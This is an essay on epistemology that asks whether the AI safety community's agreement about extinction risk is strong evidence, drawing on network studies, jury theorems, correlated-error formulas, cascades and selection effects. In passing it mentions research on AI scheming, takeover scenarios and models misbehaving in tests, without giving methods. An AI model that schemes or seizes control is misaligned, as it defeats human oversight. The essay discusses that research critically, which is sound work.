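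A little evidence fits the curve. Hubinger, who does this research, gives an estimate of the chance of extinction that is alarming but far from certain. Marks's remark that senior staff are generally more worried is also compatible with the curve, since a very worried person can still be very unsure. Critics are harder to place. Hamiel's verdict of "absolutely preposterous" expresses great doubt about the insiders' claim but great confidence in the opposite claim, and a critic who relies on other people's research is a committed user with respect to that opposite claim.

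All this is conjecture until someone asks producers, advocates and critics for a range of probabilities as well as a single figure, and compares how wide the ranges are. Producers may also be worse judges than the curve suggests, because people who spend years on a theory or model can grow attached to it.

### How separate the AI safety community is

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom, comparing AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers. The ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as biased or unaccountable systems. Some of them object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from those harms, so they are among the critics a closed safety community would fail to hear.

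Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by its share of safety keywords, and each author by the scores of their papers. They then linked authors who had written together, including only the 4,564 with at least two papers. Of these links, 83.1% joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have.

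The divide is real, but the figure probably exaggerates it. A co-authored paper counts towards each co-author's score and so pushes them towards the same label, which means that part of the match between co-authors comes from the method. Also, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields in their papers, which is hard to reconcile with two closed groups.

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the two fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they randomly reassigned the field labels and left the network unchanged, so most of this concentration exists because a few prolific authors connect everyone, whatever their field. The evidence that the two fields are far apart is a little stronger. Within five co-authorship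 steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

Co-authorship is also an imperfect guide to which views people encounter, since a safety researcher may read ethics papers closely without ever helping to write one. The sample leaves out preprints, journals and forum posts, where much safety research appears. It also cannot show how separate the AI safety community is from the rest of machine learning, whose members are better placed than ethicists to dispute forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

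AI ethics and AI safety research share some concerns. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers on risks that more capable AI might bring, but both dealt heavily with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the ethics papers from two established conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they gathered most of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

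People disagree about which research counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining the field as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Whether AI safety experts broadly agree about extinction depends on how the field is defined. They don't if ethics researchers count as AI safety experts, and if ethics researchers are excluded, the agreement partly reflects that exclusion.

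Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They examined online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in a university club. The student meets like-minded people on forums, takes a job building language models and spends free time reading the safety research that the same community posts online.

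This is better support for premise 1 than the journalists' sketch of life at Anthropic, though it does not measure how often members hear a good objection. Ahmed and colleagues also describe members as spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. They treat this as a source of influence over the debate, but it should also bring members into contact with colleagues who disagree.

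### Disagreement inside the community

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two disputed it. One of the two, Alex Turner, argued that language models usually grasp what people mean, whereas earlier arguments imagined an AI that took instructions too literally. He thought an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose was more concerned about extreme, permanent inequality (around a 5% chance) than about a takeover (around 1%). The experts also disagreed about whether the first human-level AI would resemble current language models (seven thought so and four did not) and whether campaigning for a pause does any good.

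Many of their complaints about their own field matched those of its critics. Nine worried about its reliance on abstract theoretical arguments, eight called it too insular and four saw too little independent thought. Ole Jorgensen suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

These counts are minimums, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. They also can't show how common dissent is, because McLean looked for people with a range of opinions. Even so, everyone interviewed accepted to some extent that AI is an existential risk, one that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Members can argue fiercely about how AI might cause a disaster and still seldom hear from anyone who doubts that it could. The sample also had a gap at the most worried end, because nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute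 (MIRI), an influential early safety organisation with a very pessimistic founder.

Most of the complaints about insularity describe a bubble. Experts said that colleagues neglected academic venues, social science and AI ethics, and that their jargon put newcomers off. More seriously, Holly Elmore suspected that the rationalists, an online community from which much of AI safety grew, had deliberately kept to themselves to work with like-minded people and keep "dumb" people out. If she is right, some members discount outsiders in advance, as people in an echo chamber do. But the interviews are evidence against a complete echo chamber, since senior members criticised the community, many of them under their own names, and urged it to listen to outsiders.

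Critics' vocabulary can also discredit people in advance. Anyone who thinks of the laboratories as a psychosis factory can already explain each new warning, and every additional insider who speaks out seems to confirm that explanation. Nguyen notes that echo chambers can treat outsiders who reached their views independently as if they were all repeating one source. Critics do the same when they apply the bubble argument to every worried expert without checking whether that expert belongs to the community.

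### Why safety researchers built outside universities

Celia Ford's Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field came to train, fund and publish its own researchers. Transformer has ties to the community Ford criticises, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety work.

The community became separate partly because researchers whose work universities did not take seriously had to do it elsewhere. David Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics regarded research on aligning AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

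Defenders also give practical reasons. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, far more than a university can afford, and only the developers have full access to the best models. Federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. Peer review is slow, and in computer science it is often poor because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who work for an AI company get better access but face other restrictions. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than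 whether it was sound.

These are good reasons for publishing fast, and mainstream machine-learning researchers also post their papers online before review, but they are weaker reasons for avoiding outside criticism. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Ford that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. That makes the argument partly circular, because the belief that AGI is near becomes a reason to skip the review that might have challenged it. Krueger says one reason safety researchers gave him for not publishing in academic venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That reason has nothing to do with speed, and it is close to a description of an epistemic bubble by someone inside it.

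The separation has caused problems. Researchers who work on language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, keep rediscovering existing methods. Ford also quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden aims, to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. These researchers take the risk seriously, but warn that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour.

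The gap may be closing. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The newcomers will make the field less closed only if they bring their own methods and objections rather than learning everything from the people already there.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

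A closed group may agree because its members know something. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that outsiders may rely on experts' agreement when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, a common bias or a wish to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a consensus report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

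Boaz Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the experts share standards, have varied evidence that seems to point the same way, and are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. He does not require unanimity, but his example of a consensus is the view that HIV causes AIDS, which very few scientists dispute. No particular probability of extinction from AI has that much support. Even the agreement in Field's survey that researchers should be concerned is much weaker. Within the AI safety community, however, nearly everyone accepts that AI could cause a vast catastrophe, and we can apply Miller's conditions to that agreement.

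**Shared standards.** People have to mean the same thing by the claim they agree on. Boaz Miller's example of failure is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which won wide support partly because each delegation could read terms such as "reproductive rights" in its own way. Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes" can also be read in different ways. McLean's experts variously feared a takeover, permanent inequality, a collapse of trust in institutions and a future in which people live on a kind of wildlife reserve. They also disagreed about standards of evidence, specifically how much weight abstract arguments deserve.

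People can share standards without sharing an interpretation. Physicists use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it means, and Boaz Miller would limit the consensus to what they all accept. For AI, what all sides accept covers much less than the warnings do. Insiders and security specialists agree that the summer's break-ins happened, but they interpret them differently, and their agreement about the events doesn't support either interpretation.

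**Varied evidence.** If several types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern probably isn't a quirk of one instrument. Agreement is likewise worth more when people have reached it by different methods, and less when they share sources (the calculation comes later). Even a large group of people may be relying on the same evidence. For about thirty years doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. An influential 1954 paper, the belief that bacteria could not survive in the stomach and the commercial interests of drug companies all contributed to their shared error.

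The evidence about AI has become more varied. Hubinger told McLean that theory had been the best anyone could do while models were too weak to test, and that experiments now looked far more useful. Since then, experiments and real break-ins have added support for the claim that AI could do serious damage. The case that it could cause extinction still depends mainly on theory and on extrapolation from weaker systems. Boaz Miller also requires that nobody ignore evidence on the other side, which here would include Turner's observation that language models are good at understanding what people want.

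**Social diversity.** Even varied evidence can have a hidden common cause. Boaz Miller imagines several types of study that find passive smoking harmless but all turn out to have been partly funded by tobacco companies. A consensus is more trustworthy if it includes people with different employers, funders and backgrounds, partly because nobody can list every bias in advance.

The AI safety community meets this condition poorly. Ford describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers share friends, homes and donors, and much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Gillian Hadfield told McLean that safety researchers misunderstand human values because they do not consult social scientists.

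More diverse groups are also concerned about AI risk, including the AI Impacts respondents and LEAP's economists and policy specialists. But their diversity supports their own lower estimates, not Hubinger's.

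## How much agreement is worth when people share sources

Agreement is worth less when people rely on the same evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much less. It tests premise 2 of the bubble argument, that insiders' agreement has few independent sources, and premise 3, that such agreement is weak evidence. The calculation starts with the opposite case, a crowd whose members all judge independently.

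### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet calculated how often a majority vote gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two assumptions. Every judge must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above one half. The judges must also be independent, which means that learning that one of them is right does not change the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

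If independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The same happens with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Tails will outnumber heads quite often in 11 tosses, but rarely in 101.

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. The majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%. Experts may be right less than half the time on very specific claims. In the encyclopedia's example, a climate panel may easily recognise that the world will warm but miss that it will warm by 2.3 degrees. Human extinction through AI within a stated decade is also a specific claim. If it were true, most experts might fail to foresee it, so their doubts are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests. But a claim that specific is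 also less likely to be true in the first place.

### The effective number of judgements

Experts on AI risk mostly give probabilities or dates, not votes. For numerical estimates there is a simple way to measure what a crowd loses when its members are not independent. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are typically of the same size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent people:

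effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. The formula follows from the variance, which measures how widely errors spread. If each person's error has variance s², the average error of n independent people has variance s²/n. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the group does as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people.

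| Correlation r | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people are worth about five independent ones. A group with correlation r can't be worth more than 1/r independent people, however large it is. Each person's error has a private part and a part that everyone shares, and r is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging cancels the private parts but not the shared part. For a group of 100 with a correlation of 0.2, lowering the correlation to 0.05 helps far more than recruiting another million people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such ceilings for dependent sources in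 general and called them "remarkably low".

The correlation r in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions. Two good thermometers agree because they measure the same temperature, so their agreement does not show that they share a fault. To measure r, researchers therefore need questions with known answers.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used test questions with known answers to study 28 panels of human experts. In a study of how radioactive material disperses, the average correlation among eight experts was about 0.55, which makes them worth fewer than two independent experts. Five property investment managers had an average correlation of 0.32 and were worth about 2.2. Both results are rough, because Kallen and Cooke recorded only whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth. They could reject independence in about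 half of the panels, which they thought was fewer than many people would expect. However, most of the other panels had answered few test questions, so they could easily have missed a real correlation.

AI models can answer many more questions than a human panel. Kohli asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

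*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 AI judges and found them worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families, so adding a judge from a new family was more useful than adding one from a family already included. Neither result measures human experts, but both show how much error judges can share without consulting one another.

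Nobody knows r for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because none of those forecasts can be checked yet. If the errors of the 2,778 researchers in the AI Impacts survey had a correlation of just 0.05, their forecasts would together be worth those of about 20 independent people. A survey this large shows precisely what researchers believe, but it cannot remove an error that they share. LEAP, a panel that answers new questions every month, could eventually estimate r from its members' short-term forecasts, though r might differ for questions about the distant future.

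The formula supports only part of premise 3. It shows that the thousandth person to agree adds almost nothing, but the first few can add a great deal if they judge well. If five independent people are each correct 90% of the time, their majority is correct about 99% of the time, compared with about 68% if each is correct 60% of the time.

### How people who never meet come to share errors

Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but they do not make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several shared causes that can push people towards the same answer. People may have the same evidence, such as one witness's testimony, they may have learned the same concepts and methods, or they may be judging under the same bad conditions, such as noise or heat.

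So two AI researchers who have never met can share an error because both read *Superintelligence* as students, rely on the same test results or trained under mentors who had trained together. Premise 2 of the bubble argument is therefore partly right, though for a different reason from the one in premise 1. Shared papers and data would link insiders' judgements even if insiders seldom spoke to one another, and they link sceptics' judgements too.

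The jury theorem's result changes a great deal when everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose the evidence points the right way 75% of the time, and each judge then has a 70% chance of being right. The other 25% of the time it misleads, and each judge has only a 30% chance. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of 11 is now right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for independent judges, and a majority of 101 is right 75% of the time, compared with 98%. Adding more judges would not raise that figure, because the evidence points the right way only 75% of the time. The correlation between any two judges in this example is only 0.125, so even a weak correlation can severely limit the accuracy of a large majority.

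Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem that, on assumptions they consider defensible, large groups judge better than small ones but are still fallible. Extra judges correct one another's misreadings of the evidence, but the group can still be wrong if the evidence itself is misleading.

### Goldman's followers and Coady's reply

Some people agree with an expert only because they copied them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks whether the number of followers should make an outsider more confident that those beliefs are true. His answer uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

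Suppose a leader endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The leader's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. If a follower always copies the leader, the ratio for their two endorsements together is (80% × 100%) / (20% × 100%), which is still 4. The ratio also stays at 4 if the follower goes along with the leader only 40% of the time, regardless of whether the claim is true, because the two 40% figures cancel. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*.

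A second person's agreement with the leader adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, if someone agrees 90% of the time when the leader is right and 45% when the leader is wrong, their agreement doubles the ratio to 8. Goldman describes two ways a person can become able to tell true claims from false ones. They may check the claim without relying on the leader, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or they may listen to the leader's reasons, think of objections the leader never considered, and agree only after finding the objections fail.

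Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. But he thinks outsiders can often presume that scientists are partly independent, because scientists criticise one another's work.

David Coady rejected Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2006), though he granted that counting heads is often a bad idea. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his reply with a weather forecaster. Several sensible people believe the forecaster's prediction of a cold day because they know the forecaster's record of accuracy. They cannot forecast the weather, but they can be good judges of forecasters. An outsider who has never heard of the forecaster therefore learns something from their trust in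 the forecaster.

The two philosophers disagree about what the outsider knows. Goldman's calculation takes the leader's reliability as fixed, but Coady points out that an outsider is usually unsure of it. Suppose the outsider thinks the leader is equally likely to be the expert described above or a charlatan who endorses a random half of all claims. The leader's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. Followers who choose carefully whom to believe can convince the outsider that the leader is a real expert, which raises the ratio towards 4. They cannot raise it above 4, because they know nothing about the claim except what the leader told them.

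Most real experts fall between copying and complete independence. Alves and Posselt cite the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument about two experts who read the same new book and judge it separately, each using their own training. Hearing both endorse its conclusion gives an outsider more reason to believe it than hearing one. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning researcher adds some evidence by accepting an argument from *Superintelligence* after testing it against what they know about neural networks. A newcomer who adopts Hubinger's probability because he is respected adds only what Coady's reply allows, which is very little if the newcomer learned whom to respect from the same community.

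### When people see one another's conclusions

Copying can also be sensible for each individual and still deprive the group of information. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested this with two urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A carried one mark, and two-thirds of those in urn B carried the other. The experimenters chose an urn at random without revealing which. Participants then took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. They heard the earlier announcements but didn't see the earlier draws.

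Suppose the first two people both draw an A ball and announce urn A. A third person who draws a B ball should still announce A, since two draws for A outweigh one for B. The same is true for everyone after that. This is an *information cascade*, in which people reasonably ignore their own information and follow those before them. In the experiment, cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early announcements matched. However long the line grows, its agreement is no stronger evidence than the first two draws. When those draws match, they point to the wrong urn one time in five, and a cascade then leads everyone to announce the wrong urn.

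Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that participants reasoned this way, because the rule "follow your own signal" explained their own data much better. If people lean towards their own evidence, real cascades are easier to break than ideal ones, and each additional person who agrees adds a little more information.

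People can also influence one another when they answer at the same time. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average and others saw everyone's estimates. Students who saw the average or the individual estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) summarises the finding by saying that access to others' predictions makes predictions more correlated and can make a crowd perform worse.

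Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They asked 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, then to revise their answers after seeing the average estimate of their neighbours in a network. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average became more accurate. People whose first answers were far off tended to revise them more, so the average moved towards the answers of those who had been nearly right. In centralised networks, where everyone saw the answer of one person in the middle, the group's average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was closer to the truth.

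Influence therefore helps when the people who know least are also the most willing to change their minds. That may be true of calories, but it is much less certain for AI risk, because both Hamiel and the most pessimistic insiders express great confidence. The shape of the network also matters, because a mistake by one well-connected author could spread widely. The co-authorship data showed that a few prolific authors link much of the research on AI safety and ethics.

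How researchers collect opinions also affects what agreement is worth. The AI Impacts survey gathered its answers privately, so respondents could not copy one another, although they had all seen the same news. An open letter shows each new signatory who has already signed. In a Delphi study such as MIT's, participants usually see the group's replies, so their final answers can be closer together than their first ones were.

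### Zollman's models of slow and fast communities

In the urn experiment, people saw other people's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists share their evidence fully and honestly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he adapted a model from economics in which scientists choose between two methods, such as two treatments for a disease. They know how well the old method works. The new one is slightly better, but they don't know this for sure. In each round, every scientist uses whichever method looks better, observes the results, and updates their opinion using those results and the results of colleagues they are in contact with.

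In simulations, communities in which everyone was in contact reached agreement sooner but settled on the worse method more often. When the new method had an unlucky run of early results, everyone heard about it at once and abandoned the method, so nobody collected the data that could have corrected the mistake. In sparser networks those results spread slowly, so some scientists kept testing the new method long enough to discover its advantage. In a 2010 paper Zollman used the idea to help explain why doctors were wrong about stomach ulcers for so long. He also found that stubborn scientists can protect a well-connected community in the same way, as long as they can still change their minds eventually.

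Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later narrowed the finding in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that sparse communication clearly helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the methods are almost equally good or when there are few scientists and they have little data. For easier problems, more communication did little harm and saved time.

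Research on AI risk fits the hard case fairly well, and the model supports both sides of the dispute. David Krueger recalled that most academics once considered research on aligning AI very fringe. Had the early safety researchers deferred to them, they would not have gathered the evidence that has since persuaded some of those academics. Their separation from the universities helped them to keep pursuing a neglected idea. But the safety community is closely connected. If an early study convinced all its members that one kind of failure was the main danger, they might stop testing other possibilities, including that the danger is small.

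### Where the arguments about AI came from

Some of the main arguments for concern are much older than the AI safety community. In a 1951 lecture the British computer pioneer Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should then expect them to take control. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener made a different argument in *Science*, that if people set a purpose for a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion".

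These three arguments do not come from independent sources. Good worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and Wiener discussed his ideas with Turing in 1947. Turing pointed to the novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines taking over in *Erewhon* (1872). But each argument has a different weak point. Showing that self-improvement soon runs into limits would refute Good's argument without affecting Wiener's worry about badly chosen purposes. None of the three men had an advanced AI system to observe, so their agreement shows that the worry occurs to able people who think about such machines, but is only weak evidence that the worry is correct.

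Insiders still use these arguments. Hubinger's concern about recursive self-improvement goes back to Good, and Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which a system delivers exactly what people asked for, goes back to Wiener. Between about 2000 and 2014, a handful of writers developed the arguments into the modern case for AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early argument for instrumental convergence in 2008. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Good in *Superintelligence* (2014).

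Many people in AI safety learned the argument for catastrophe from these few authors or from people who had read them, so premise 2 is largely correct about the theoretical case. But those who looked for flaws in the argument and still accept it have taken Goldman's second route, and their agreement is worth more than that of people who adopted the argument without testing it. McLean's interviews suggest that the community contains both kinds of people.

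### Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried about AI in 2023, after long careers outside the AI safety community. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer believed that. Part of his reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things at the same time and then share all of it, which human brains cannot do. He came to suspect that digital intelligence might be superior to biological intelligence.

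Bengio had also thought that human-level AI was probably decades away, if not longer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that it might take as little as five years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. That May, both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's agreement with the safety community is worth more than that of two new recruits. Both had spent decades building the technology and had previously given the danger little attention, so they were not repeating what their teachers had told them. But they were not fully independent of each other, because they were longtime friends and collaborators and were reacting to the same few language models. Famous converts also attract more attention than people who look at the same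 evidence and don't change their minds. Yann LeCun, for example, who shared their Turing Award and knows the technology equally well, continued to dismiss the fear of extinction.

They relied on their own expertise to conclude that AI may soon match or exceed people, and Hinton's point about shared learning draws little on the safety literature. But to argue that such AI might escape control, both have used points that the community had already published, for instance that a system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining more power. On that claim, they are closer to Lackey's experts who have read the same book. An outsider should therefore count their changes of mind as substantial new evidence about how fast AI is improving, and as a smaller addition to the evidence that it would cause a catastrophe.

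### Whether shared evidence is a defect

Much of the evidence that insiders now cite comes from the same experiments. When hundreds of researchers read the same test results and become more worried, their judgements become more correlated, and the effective number of independent judgements falls. This also happens whenever a field learns something, though a critic could present it as a weakness.

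Suppose 11 people each make one private observation, and each observation points the right way 60% of the time. If they vote without talking, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they pool their observations first, they all reach the same conclusion, which is also right about 75% of the time. Their judgements now have a correlation of 1, so by the formula they are worth a single judgement, but that judgement draws on all 11 observations. An outsider would be wrong to treat it as the opinion of one person who is right 60% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about deliberation, which makes people's judgements less independent but usually improves each of them.

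Pooling works this way when people share observations. If they share only conclusions, as in the urn experiment, most of the information never reaches the group. For AI, the important difference is between a researcher who has read how a model behaved in a test and one who has only heard that colleagues found the behavior alarming. Outsiders can treat agreement as a judgment based on the evidence if the methods and results are published, but they have little more than the conclusions when laboratories keep the evidence private.

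Shared evidence can also mislead everyone at once, so new evidence helps most when it has different weaknesses. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who run separate tests on one patient. Something unusual in the patient's body could make all the tests fail, even though they look independent. Experiments on models from several AI companies have a similar limitation, because developers train their models in similar ways, and Kohli's results show that models from different families make many of the same mistakes. If all the models misbehave in a test, they may just be reacting in the same way to an artificial scenario. But similar training may also have given every leading model a real tendency to misbehave, which is what the insiders fear. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the tests, preferably including some designed by people who expect to find no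 such tendency.

An outsider can also count shared evidence twice. Suppose someone reads the reports of the summer's break-ins and raises their estimate of the danger. If they then learn that a thousand insiders are alarmed by the same reports, they should raise that estimate again only for what the insiders add, such as a better understanding of what the incidents mean or knowledge of unreleased models.

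## Selection and self-interest among insiders

The members of a field can all agree on its central claim without influencing one another or sharing a source. This happens when only people persuaded by the claim join the field, so those who disagree work elsewhere. Statisticians call this distortion a *selection effect*.

### How a field can agree without copying

Suppose 10,000 people each examine the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, without talking to one another. If the argument is sound, 500 of them accept it. If it is unsound, 300 do. Everyone who accepts it goes to work on AI safety, and everyone else returns to their old job. An outsider who then polls the field will find that 100% of its members accept the argument, whether or not it is sound, so the unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

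The members in this example judged independently, so a correction for shared sources would leave the effective number of judgements at 500. The formula does not account for the people who never joined.

The informative figure is the share persuaded among everyone who examined the argument, which is 5% if it is sound and 3% if it is not. If we learned that it persuaded one randomly chosen examiner, the likelihood ratio in favor of its being sound would be 5/3, or about 1.7. The full count would be close to decisive, since an unsound argument expected to persuade 300 people would almost never persuade 500 by chance. But to use the count, an outsider has to know how many people examined the argument and how many of them an unsound argument would have persuaded. Nobody knows either number for AI risk, and nobody counts the people who read *Superintelligence*, found it unconvincing and moved on.

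Growth in the field is hard to interpret for the same reason. The twentyfold rise in applications to the training programme MATS could mean that the arguments now persuade a larger share of those who hear them, or only that far more people have heard them. Likewise, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), but we can infer little about opinion in those companies without knowing how many of their colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign.

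Selection also pushes up a field's estimates of risk. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. If only researchers who gave it at least 10% had moved into AI safety, the median there would be at least 10%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### The Summit on Existential Security survey

A survey from February 2026 shows how hard such figures are to interpret. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in work on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the average 34%. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the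 median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

Answers on the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest equals the median that machine-learning researchers gave to most of the similar questions in the AI Impacts survey. A selection effect would produce this pattern. People who put the risk at 0.1% seldom make a career of reducing it, so low estimates are missing, while the people who remain still disagree widely. The organisers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention.

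The same selection may have made the estimated AGI date earlier, because someone who expects AGI in 2100 has less reason to work on its dangers now. The median LEAP expert gave 2050, even though LEAP's definition left out physical work and so should be easier to meet.

The 25% covers either extinction or a permanent loss of control, from any cause, so it is also not an estimate of extinction through AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought disempowerment was the more serious possibility.

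Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the organisers had produced and presented the results. In his account, they invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of its most central advocates, polled them, and then reported what "leaders and key thinkers" believe. He guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. His main example was that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on the danger that a group of people will use AI to seize power, a priority that several widely read memos had promoted.

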